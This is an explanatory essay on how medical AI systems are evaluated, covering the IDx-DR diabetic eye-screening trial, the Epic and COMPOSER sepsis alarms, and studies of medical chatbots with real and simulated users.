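IDx-DR uses four photographs, two of each eye. One program checks that they are sharp and well exposed and that they show the right part of the retina. Detectors, most of them neural networks, then look for typical signs of the disease, such as small bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another learned program combines their outputs into a single answer on whether the patient has more than mild disease, which calls for a specialist.

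Between January and July 2017, ten American primary care clinics enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye before took the photographs after four hours of training.

Separate people established the ground truth using separate equipment. Certified photographers used a second camera that captured more than twice as much of the retina, and also scanned the retina's thickness. Three expert readers in Wisconsin graded these photographs by majority vote, without seeing the software's answers. If they had graded IDx-DR's own photographs instead, any disease outside the frame would not have been counted as a miss, because the readers could not have seen it either.

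Before the trial began, the researchers, with input from the FDA, set targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The software flagged 173 of the 198 people with disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. In the main analysis, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%). Specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%), after a correction for the extra high-risk patients the clinics recruited to get enough cases. The software gave an answer for 819 of the 852 people with a completed expert grading, or 96.1% (94.6% to 97.3%).

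Abràmoff and colleagues say that the system exceeded its targets, and the central estimates did. But the formal statistical test was easier to pass, because it only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The interval for sensitivity is well above 75% but extends below 85%. Another 40 people had no completed expert grading, and if the software had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The trial is good evidence that IDx-DR finds about four in five cases or more under these conditions, but it doesn't establish that the true figure is at least 85%.

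The software also flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease. That is reassuring, but 16 cases are too few to rule out a miss rate of up to about 17%.

### Why the targets and the lock matter

A developer who tests on stored images can see the results and then adjust the software, drop awkward photographs or choose a target that makes the results look better. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a program on the same 198 patients with disease, and every version has a true sensitivity of 85%. The measured sensitivities will vary by chance, with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best of them will score around 90% on average, so a team that reported this score accurately would still overstate the program's sensitivity. Real versions share many errors, so the overstatement would be smaller.

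The IDx-DR trial closed off these options. IDx paid for the trial and Abràmoff had ties to the company, so there was good reason for precautions. An outside contractor locked the software before the first patient, did all the maintenance, and kept the images and results from IDx until the data were final.

An almost identical version of the system had reached 97% sensitivity on laboratory images, about ten percentage points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to the trial's more demanding ground truth, novice photographers and less selected patients, which are all closer to real use than the laboratory conditions were.

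The trial used one model of camera and excluded people with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision, so it did not show how well IDx-DR works with other cameras or for those patients. Measured accuracy also depends on the grading scheme used as the reference. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a 2025 review, describes a test of IDx-DR in a Dutch diabetes programme, where sensitivity was 91% under one grading scheme and 68% under another. A patient may also take "no disease detected" to mean healthy eyes, although IDx-DR checks for only one disease. It did not flag 6 of the 11 trial participants who had a possible sign of glaucoma.

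Clinic staff never saw the software's diagnoses during the trial, so the trial was an example of silent running. It could measure the software's accuracy, but not whether patients would go to a specialist or keep their sight. The results are for the locked version of the software, and how far they apply to an updated version depends on regulators' rules for software changes.

### Refusing a poor photograph

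The image-quality check is a fail-safe that refers the patient to a specialist when the photograph is poor. A poor photograph is easier to detect than an unfamiliar patient record because blur and darkness are visible in the image itself.

In the trial, operators could try three times, then widen the pupils with eye drops and try three more times. Nearly a quarter of participants needed the drops. The software still gave no result for 33 people, and 10 of them had disease, so giving all 33 an all-clear would have been dangerous.

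Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away, and results could take ten weeks. Google's system could in principle give an answer in ten minutes.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. The nurses screened dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose photographs failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean lost wages and a long trip. Slow internet caused further delays. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the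 morning and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because a referral might cause them hardship.

The researchers eventually changed the fallback so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patient's records and could decide whether the trip was necessary (Beede 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

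The software could still read photographs accurately. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of Google's system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked each image as a safeguard. Its rejections of photographs may often have been right too, although even a correct rejection means a day's travel for the patient. In an earlier test on stored Thai photographs, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, expert adjudicators reviewed a sample of images on which the algorithm and local graders disagreed about quality, and sided with the algorithm 71% of the time.

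### What a stricter check does to 1,000 patients

Imagine that a clinic screens 1,000 people, 200 of whom have disease that needs a specialist. The photographs are clear for 800 people, hazy for 150 and useless for 50, and disease is equally common in each group. The software finds 95% of the disease in clear photographs and 70% in hazy ones. It also raises a false alarm for 10% of the healthy people it analyses. A lenient quality check rejects only the useless photographs, while a strict one also rejects the hazy ones.

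| | Lenient check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Patients refused | 50 | 200 |
| Cases missed among analysed patients | 17 of 190 | 8 of 160 |
| Sensitivity, leaving out refused patients | 91% | 95% |
| Share of all 200 cases that the software itself finds | 86.5% | 76% |
| Patients referred | 299 | 416 |
| Healthy patients referred | 116 | 224 |

The strict check avoids nine misses but adds 117 referrals, or 13 for each extra case found. A developer who reports only the third row can raise the score by refusing more difficult photographs, even though the software then finds fewer ill people. Counting every refusal as a referral doesn't solve the problem if the developer reports only sensitivity. Counted this way, the strict check finds 96% of cases, but its specificity falls to 72%, compared with 85.5% for the lenient check.

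The strict check's advantage also depends on patients keeping their appointments. Suppose 80% attend when the software has found disease, but only 40% attend when they know only that a photograph failed. About 142 people with disease then reach a specialist under the lenient check, compared with about 138 under the strict check. In this example, the strict check gets more of them to a specialist only if refused patients attend at more than 70% of the rate of patients with a positive result. That threshold equals the software's sensitivity on hazy photographs, because the lenient check would give that share of the refused patients with disease a positive result, and they would then attend at the higher rate.

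Leaving out patients for whom the software gave no result made little difference in the IDx-DR trial because there were few of them. With the ten who had disease included, the software itself found 173 of 208 cases, or 83%. Leaving such patients out matters far more when they make up a third of the total.

### Results from routine use

*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to screen 875 inpatients at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany, in 2020 and 2021. Staff could not get a full set of photographs from 10.5% of them, and the software rejected the images of another 26.1%, which left 63.4% with a result. The researchers did not use eye drops, which carry a small risk when no eye doctor is present, and did not allow another attempt after the software rejected an image. The American trial had allowed both,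 and it had also excluded people with known advanced disease. These differences probably explain much of the gap between the 4% of patients without a result in the American trial and the 37% in Karlsburg.

The patients without a result were about 15 years older on average than those with one, and often had narrow pupils or cataracts. Staff failed to get a full set of photographs from 37% of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye. Leaving such people out of an accuracy score removes many of those who most need a specialist. Training also mattered. One medical student's share of refused images fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months.

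When IDx-DR gave a result, it found 94.4% of severe disease. It rated the disease as more serious than the examining ophthalmologist did in 41.0% of patients, and as less serious in 4.8%. Hunfeld and colleagues regard overestimates as the safe kind of error, which is reasonable if a specialist is nearby but less so if the patient lives in rural Thailand. Some of the higher ratings may also have been correct. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes directly found only 33% to 73% of the disease that expert graders saw in photographs.

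A quality check can also reject too few images, so a low rejection rate alone does not show that a program detects disease well. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) describes a different program, tested on 686 eyes in India. Human graders judged 50 of the eyes unreadable, many because of cataracts, but the program accepted 99.5% of all images. It detected 78.9% of the cases that needed referral, but only 26.5% of cases of macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina that can destroy sharp vision.

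*The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, a 2026 review, reports two randomised trials in which more patients attended follow-up after AI screening. In ACCESS, which enrolled young people with diabetes, everyone offered AI screening during a diabetes visit completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of those who got an ordinary referral and education. Of the participants with abnormal results, 64% then saw an eye-care provider, compared with 22% in the control group. In Rwanda, 51.5% of patients attended follow-up after an immediate AI-supported result, compared with 39.6% after a delayed human one.

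Evidence from ordinary practice is weaker but consistent. The Ophthalmologist's *AI boosts diabetic eye care access* describes a study of 3,745 adults referred by primary care clinics to the eye centre at Johns Hopkins. Patients referred through AI screening were more likely to see a specialist, and the difference was largest among African American patients. The study used past records from a single health system, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the result.

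Even with good follow-up, many patients do not see a specialist. If software with the American trial's 87% sensitivity screened 100 people with disease, and 64% of those it flagged saw a specialist, as in ACCESS, only about 56 of the 100 would see one.

No one has yet measured whether AI screening saves sight. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) says researchers still need to find out whether better access changes patients' long-term vision. The case for a benefit is indirect but reasonable. Hunfeld and colleagues cite evidence that screening and early treatment cut the risk of blindness from retinopathy by about 56%, so finding and treating more patients ought to help.

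*Effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening in preventing vision loss from diabetes*, an abstract on the website of IDx-DR's maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, estimates the benefit with a computer model. In the model, 1,535 people per 100,000 lose vision after five years with AI screening, compared with 1,625 with exams by an eye-care provider. The difference of 90 per 100,000 would mean 27,000 fewer Americans losing vision, but it depends on the model's assumptions about who gets screened, referred and treated. A trial to confirm it would need to follow roughly 300,000 people in each group for five years to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, though a trial among patients at higher risk could be much smaller.

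## Sepsis alarms: from stored records to hospital wards

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, can kill within days. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates of 48.9 million cases and about 11 million deaths a year worldwide. Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and intravenous fluids, and patients do better the sooner treatment starts. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research that links each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality.

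Early sepsis is easy to miss because its signs are vague. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the intensive care doctor Tom Valley explains that it can be hard to tell which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care. Hospital records contain clues, such as a rising pulse or falling blood pressure. Nobody can watch every patient's record all day, so hospitals use software to do it.

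### From a record to an alarm

Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software runs in more than half of American hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Every 15 to 20 minutes, the model takes a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other entries, gives each a fixed weight and combines them into a score from 0 to 100. Epic set the weights using about 405,000 past patient encounters. The software alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. Epic recommends a threshold between 5 and 8. A lower threshold catches more cases but produces more false alarms.

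Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. The AUC does not depend on the choice of threshold.

### The Michigan validation

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, which had played no part in building it. They counted a stay as sepsis if it either met the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance criteria or the patient had a relevant diagnosis code, two signs of inflammation throughout the body and one sign of organ dysfunction within six hours. By this definition, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis.

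The AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18% of the total) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have to assess eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Clinicians had already given timely antibiotics to most of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged. The model identified 183 who had not received them in time, or one for every 38 flagged patients.

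Epic disputed these findings. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had used a low threshold suited to a rapid response team. It said doctors and ordinary ward nurses would need a higher one, and that each hospital should tune the system before using it. Epic added that the model would probably have identified those 183 patients, whom staff might otherwise have missed.

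Hospitals need to choose a threshold that suits their staff, but no threshold would have improved the AUC of 0.63, and a higher one would have missed even more cases. The 183 patients are a better argument for the model. Doing 38 assessments to treat one patient earlier could be reasonable if staff do them all carefully and the alarm comes early enough to help. Nurses who have seen dozens of false alarms may pay less attention to the next one.

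Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the moment a clinician intervened. He considers this definition imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients, though he doesn't think Epic's analysis was wrong. The gap between Epic's AUC and Michigan's therefore reflects different definitions as well as different hospitals, and the study cannot separate their effects.

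### How a model can copy doctors' suspicion

Epic's definition of onset points to a deeper problem. A model can score well without giving doctors any new information. Suppose a model's only rule is to raise the alarm when someone orders a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. Among 1,000 patients, 50 develop sepsis. Doctors order cultures for 45 of them before the formal criteria for sepsis are met, and for 95 of the other 950 patients. The model then has a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 90% and an AUC of 0.90, all from predictions made before the official onset. But it is useless, because a doctor already suspected an infection every time the alarm went off. If the tester counts only predictions made before the order, the model never raises an alarm and its AUC is 0.5.

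Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the data the model uses to predict it. The first Epic model was at particular risk because its inputs included antibiotics.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) looked for leakage in 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (used when doctors suspect sepsis) as a sign that clinicians had recognised the illness. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers then scored the model three times, each time leaving out more of the later predictions.

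| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, a flagged patient was no more likely to have sepsis than a patient picked at random.

The method may exaggerate the drop, partly because an earlier cut-off gives the model less data. Kamran and colleagues also used each patient's highest score. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five hours, while the others stayed in hospital for a median of 86 hours. If patients without sepsis were scored over their entire stays, they had many more chances to score high, which could explain an AUC below 0.5. But the sensitivity does not depend on the comparison patients, and the model flagged only a fifth of sepsis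 cases before clinicians acted.

The first version of Epic's sepsis model also performed poorly in another hospital system. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested it in two county emergency departments, where it caught 14.7% of sepsis cases with a median warning time of zero minutes.

### Epic's revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one set of fixed weights, and hospitals train it on data from their own past patients. It also uses a different ground truth, the international Sepsis-3 definition, which requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection.

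*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently on the same patients. Across the four systems, the AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. This is good evidence that the new version depends much less on clinicians' suspicion.

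False alarms remain a problem. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. These figures count each patient once, but staff receive repeated alerts and would need to attend to 21 to 35 of them for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint, reports an even larger effect of the counting method, with an AUC for the new version of 0.86 per patient but only 0.62 per prediction.

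The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases. If the model catches 60% of the remaining cases, it catches only about 42% of all sepsis cases, the same problem as with rejected eye photographs.

Even an alarm that sounds before the official onset of sepsis may be too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. By that standard, an alarm two hours before official onset is five hours late. But the clinicians may have suspected sepsis sooner in a survey than they would during a busy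 shift, and in the 2026 study the new model's correct alarms typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted in practice.

Distribution shift between hospitals also persists. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The second version was weakest at the two large referral centres, which treat more complex cases. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37, so neither could safely have copied the other's setting. This supports Epic's argument for local tuning, but all four health systems had tuned the model beforehand, so the study can't show how much tuning helped.

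By August 2025, according to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one.

### COMPOSER and the option of no answer

Researchers at the University of California San Diego built COMPOSER, a model that gives no score when a patient's record is too unfamiliar (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*). They were concerned about differences between hospitals and about missing data. A patient with few measurements may get a low score for that reason alone, and that score may reassure staff.

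The program works through the following steps every hour:

1. A neural network condenses the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other data into a short list of numbers. Older measurements generally count for less.
2. The program compares this list with two stored sets of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. It measures how unlike the stored examples the new patient is, and how unlike the rest each stored example is.
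3. For each set, it calculates the share of stored examples that are at least as unusual as the new patient. Statisticians call this share a p-value.
4. If the share is above 5% for either set, the program calculates a sepsis risk. If it is 5% or less for both, the program returns "indeterminate".

Suppose each set contains 1,000 examples. If 30 of the sepsis examples and 12 of the others are at least as unusual as the new patient, the shares are 3% and 1.2%, and the program gives no score. If 80 of the sepsis examples were at least as unusual, their share would be 8%, and the program would give a score.

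Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER on records from two health systems. It returned "indeterminate" for about 20% of the hourly checks on patients without sepsis and 8% of those on patients with it. Typically, only about 1% of patients with sepsis got this result on every check in the critical period, so abstention rarely removed all chance of a warning. In the second system's intensive care units, COMPOSER produced 85.5% fewer false alarms per patient hour than a simpler neural network. The networks also differed in other ways, so abstention may not explain the whole reduction. Shashikumar and colleagues also report that almost the same share of alarms were correct for both networks, 24.3% and 23.0%, which is hard to reconcile with such a large drop in false alarms.

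The researchers concede that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate result differently from a low score. The eye-screening program sends a patient with a poor photograph to a specialist, but a sepsis patient with an unfamiliar record continues to get ordinary care. Ordinary care is a reasonable safe state only if staff don't take the lack of an alarm as a sign that the patient is well.

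*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) describes a way to handle another kind of uncertainty. When COMPOSER's score falls in a range where it is unreliable, a language model first compares sepsis with conditions that resemble it, such as a blood clot in the lung.

### What the conformal guarantee covers

COMPOSER's check uses conformal prediction, a family of methods with a mathematical guarantee. If 999 stored patients and one new patient are chosen at random from the same population and ranked from most to least unusual, the new patient is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks. A test that rejects the 50 most unusual will therefore wrongly reject a new patient from this population 5% of the time, however poor the neural network is.

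Usually, the program tests each possible diagnosis this way and lists the ones that pass. On average, the list leaves out the correct diagnosis no more than 5% of the time, but the error rate can differ widely between patients. For example, the average is 5% if the rate is 3% for nine-tenths of patients and 23% for the rest.

The guarantee fails under distribution shift because a patient from a different population is no longer equally likely to have any rank. At a cancer hospital, the program might reject half the patients, which staff would notice. A change that leaves the records looking normal is more dangerous. For example, a hospital might start measuring lactate in everyone on arrival, when doctors used to order the test only for patients who worried them. Each record still resembles a stored one and passes the check, but having a lactate result no longer means that a doctor was worried,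 so a model that relied on this link will give the wrong risk. COMPOSER's designers tried to stop the network from using how often staff take measurements, but they could not anticipate every such change.

COMPOSER doesn't meet the conditions for the guarantee even at the hospital where its developers trained it. The stored examples are not a random sample, because the developers selected them partly for complete data and accurate predictions, and successive hours from one patient are not independent. If the guarantee applied, the program would reject at most about 5% of hourly checks, but it rejected 14% to 25% in the tests. The 5% is therefore best understood as a setting for how readily the program abstains. Only testing on patients can show whether abstaining is safe.

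### The San Diego deployment

On 7 December 2022, two emergency departments in San Diego started using COMPOSER to alert nurses. Doctors had reviewed its output during a silent trial, and the developers had adjusted it in response. The departments received about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses chose the option to notify a doctor immediately in just over half of cases.

Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 23 months before the alarm's launch with 1,152 from the following five months. In-hospital mortality was 10.3% before and 9.5% after. Using a statistical model that accounted for past trends, season, age, other illnesses and COVID-19, they estimated that mortality after the launch would have been 11.4% without the alarm. The estimated benefit was 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 lives.

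More than half of this benefit depends on the statistical model. Mortality fell by only about 0.8 points, and the other 1.1 points come from the model's estimate that it would otherwise have risen. A rise is plausible because the alarm was used mainly in winter, when patients with sepsis tend to do worse. But the earlier data covered only one full winter and part of another, both during the pandemic.

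A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the software from that of the training, feedback and extra attention to sepsis that came with it. Boussina and colleagues say that no other quality improvement projects were running at the time, but they had no comparison group from the same months. Mortality fell significantly at one hospital but did not change significantly at the other.

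The alarm may have changed which patients the researchers counted. Their definition of sepsis required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, and an alarm can prompt doctors to order both. The departments recorded about 7.2 patients with sepsis a day before the launch and 7.9 after it. If the extra patients were mild cases who all survived, excluding them would raise the later mortality rate from 9.5% to about 10.5%, close to the rate before the launch. But winter infections could also explain the increase, and patients were about equally ill at diagnosis in both periods, so there is no direct evidence that the alarm changed who was counted. The study did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

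Randomised trials can deal with most of these problems by comparing similar patients over the same months. Boussina and colleagues cite two small ones. In one, with 142 patients, a learned alarm reduced deaths and shortened hospital stays. In the other, at a single centre, the first Epic model increased the number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital over 28 days. A poor predictor may still help if it prompts staff to act sooner. Neither trial was large enough to reliably measure an effect as small as San Diego's. A trial would need roughly 4,000 patients with sepsis in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 11.4% to 9.5%.

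They also cite a larger study of another alarm, TREWS, which found lower mortality when a clinician confirmed the alert. The study was not randomised, and clinicians may confirm alerts more readily for patients whose sepsis is easier to recognise and treat. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, a commentary on the San Diego study, notes that few medical AI models have reached randomised trials and that even fewer have shown meaningful benefits.

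### When a correct alarm looks false

Hospitals need to keep checking an alarm after they start using it, but the treatment it prompts can distort the results. For example, an alarm might flag 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. If doctors prevent it in 12 of those 30, the records will show only 18 cases. The share of correct alarms will then appear to fall from 30% to 18%, even though the alarm helped prevent sepsis in the other 12. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, those 12 patients count as people who did not get sepsis, and the new version may give similar patients lower risk scores.

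The distortion can also make an alarm look better than it is. Sepsis-3 uses cultures and antibiotics to identify suspected infection, so an alarm that prompts doctors to order both can make a flagged patient more likely to be recorded as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues (2026) warn that this may have inflated the new Epic model's accuracy. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after its introduction, which is reassuring, although any cases it prevented could have offset the extra cases recorded.

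The San Diego team uses a dashboard to track the typical values of COMPOSER's inputs. Every two weeks, the team also calculates the model's sensitivity and the share of its alarms that were correct, and retrains the model if performance falls below a set level. The dashboard can reveal a change in patients or equipment before outcomes are known, but not whether the alarm still identifies the right people. The accuracy check is meant to measure that, but it could count an alarm as false when treatment prevented the sepsis it predicted, so preventing enough cases could trigger retraining.

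A hospital could get a clearer answer by withholding the alarm from a small, randomly chosen group of patients and recording what happens to them. Staff who believe the alarm saves lives would find that hard to accept. Wong and colleagues wanted to test both Epic versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts to care for patients.

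## Medical chatbots: exam questions, simulated patients and real users

A medical chatbot has to respond to whatever a person types, whether that is a full history or a single misspelt symptom, while a sepsis alarm takes the same kinds of measurement from every patient's record. These chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text how to write replies. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites survey evidence that one in six American adults asks a chatbot for health information at least once a month.

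### Why testers cannot cover every conversation

Suppose 12 facts matter in a patient's case, and the patient may mention or omit each one. That allows 4,096 combinations, before counting differences in wording and order. If the patient sends five more messages, and each could take ten forms, there are more than 400 million possible conversations about one case. Many chatbots also generate text partly at random, so the same message can get different advice.

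Testers can estimate a chatbot's failure rate from a sample of conversations. The 3/n bound also applies here, as long as the sample is drawn at random from the conversations to come. But developers usually write the test conversations themselves, before they know what people will ask, and the range of possible uses makes those questions harder to predict. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from a summit held by the medical journal JAMA. According to the report, generative AI can do so many tasks that it strains the usual practice of regulating a device for a stated use.

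### Exam questions and scoring criteria

The easiest test to run is a medical exam. MedQA, a popular set of multiple-choice questions from licensing exams, gives the model short cases, and a computer marks its answers. About 60% is a pass, and the best models now score close to 100% on such exams. But a patient at home has to describe the problem without the help of an exam writer, who picks out the relevant facts, puts them into medical language and narrows down the answers.

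OpenAI's HealthBench tests free-form replies instead. Each test conversation stops at a user's message, and the chatbot writes the next reply. Doctors wrote criteria for that reply, each worth a set number of points, and another language model judges which criteria the reply meets. For example, if a user reports crushing chest pain, a reply might earn ten points for advising them to call an ambulance and four for asking about breathlessness, and lose eight for suggesting a painkiller and rest. A reply that only advised calling an ambulance would score 10 out of 14, or 71%.

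These criteria are closer to real use than an exam is, but they can't show whether the user would have understood the reply or acted on it. An average over many conversations can also hide poor results on the few that involve emergencies. OpenAI says its models' HealthBench scores doubled from GPT-4o (2024) to o3 (2025). It also acknowledges a gap between what models can do and how people use them.

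Newer models still repeat many known errors. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) turned mistakes that language models had made into test questions, and medical experts validated 211 of them. Of the 12 models tested, three versions of GPT-5 did best, answering at least 39% correctly, while GPT-4o answered at most 15% correctly. The questions are deliberately hard, so the scores don't estimate how often the models make mistakes in ordinary use.

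### Simulated patients and actors

To test a whole conversation, developers can give a second language model a description of a case and tell it to play the patient. They can repeat this thousands of times at low cost, but extra runs don't make the simulation more realistic, as is also true of the simulated bodies used to test insulin pumps. The model playing the patient has the full case description and writes clearly, while a frightened person may not know all the facts of their case or explain them clearly.

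Medical schools test students using actors who learn a case and reveal some facts only when asked. Testers can use the same method to check whether a chatbot asks the right questions. However, an actor has learned which symptoms belong to the case, while a real patient may not realise that a stiff neck is related to a headache.

### The Oxford study

Bean and colleagues, mostly at Oxford, compared these shortcuts with what members of the public did. Between August and October 2024 they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. The participants, who were not ill, each read one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and responded as though it were happening to them at home. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

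Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed unanimously on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most people in the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Each of the four groups provided 600 responses.

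The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Relevant condition came up in conversations with participants | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. Controls chose the right course of action about as often, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies a success rate somewhat under half.

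Information was lost from user to chatbot and from chatbot to user. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the participant's first message left out important details in 16 of them. The participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants were hardly better at picking out the right ones. The replies were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

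Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted real users' results well. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions on the same conditions and compared each model's score with its users' results on the matching scenario. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the questions while its users got fewer than 20% of their answers right.

The researchers then replaced the participants with language models for 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, which made the chatbots look more useful than they were with real people. The simulated patients' choices were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly. When simulated patients chose the right course of action ten percentage points more often in one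 scenario than in another, real people did so only two or three points more often. There was no relationship between how well simulated patients and real people named conditions.

The study has limits. Someone with real chest pain may describe it better than a participant who was paid £2.25 to read about it, or may panic and describe it worse. The models were also poor at choosing a course of action on their own, so people who followed their advice perfectly would still often have been wrong.

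All three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on benchmarks but are unsure whether users would benefit. Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten simulated cases. Both recognised all five emergencies, while the British health service's online symptom checker missed one. But five correct answers are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 45%, and simulated cases can't show how the public would use these models. Researchers would need to repeat the Oxford experiment with current models to find out.

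### How a 95% chatbot can help fewer than half its users

The losses in the Oxford study are easier to follow with round, invented numbers. A chatbot is right in 95% of cases when it receives every important symptom, and in 50% when something important is missing. Of 1,000 users, half give a complete account. The chatbot gives right answers to 475 of them and to 250 of the others, or 725 in all. If 60% of the people who receive a right answer understand it and act on it, the chatbot has helped 435 users:

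(0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50) × 0.6 = 43.5%

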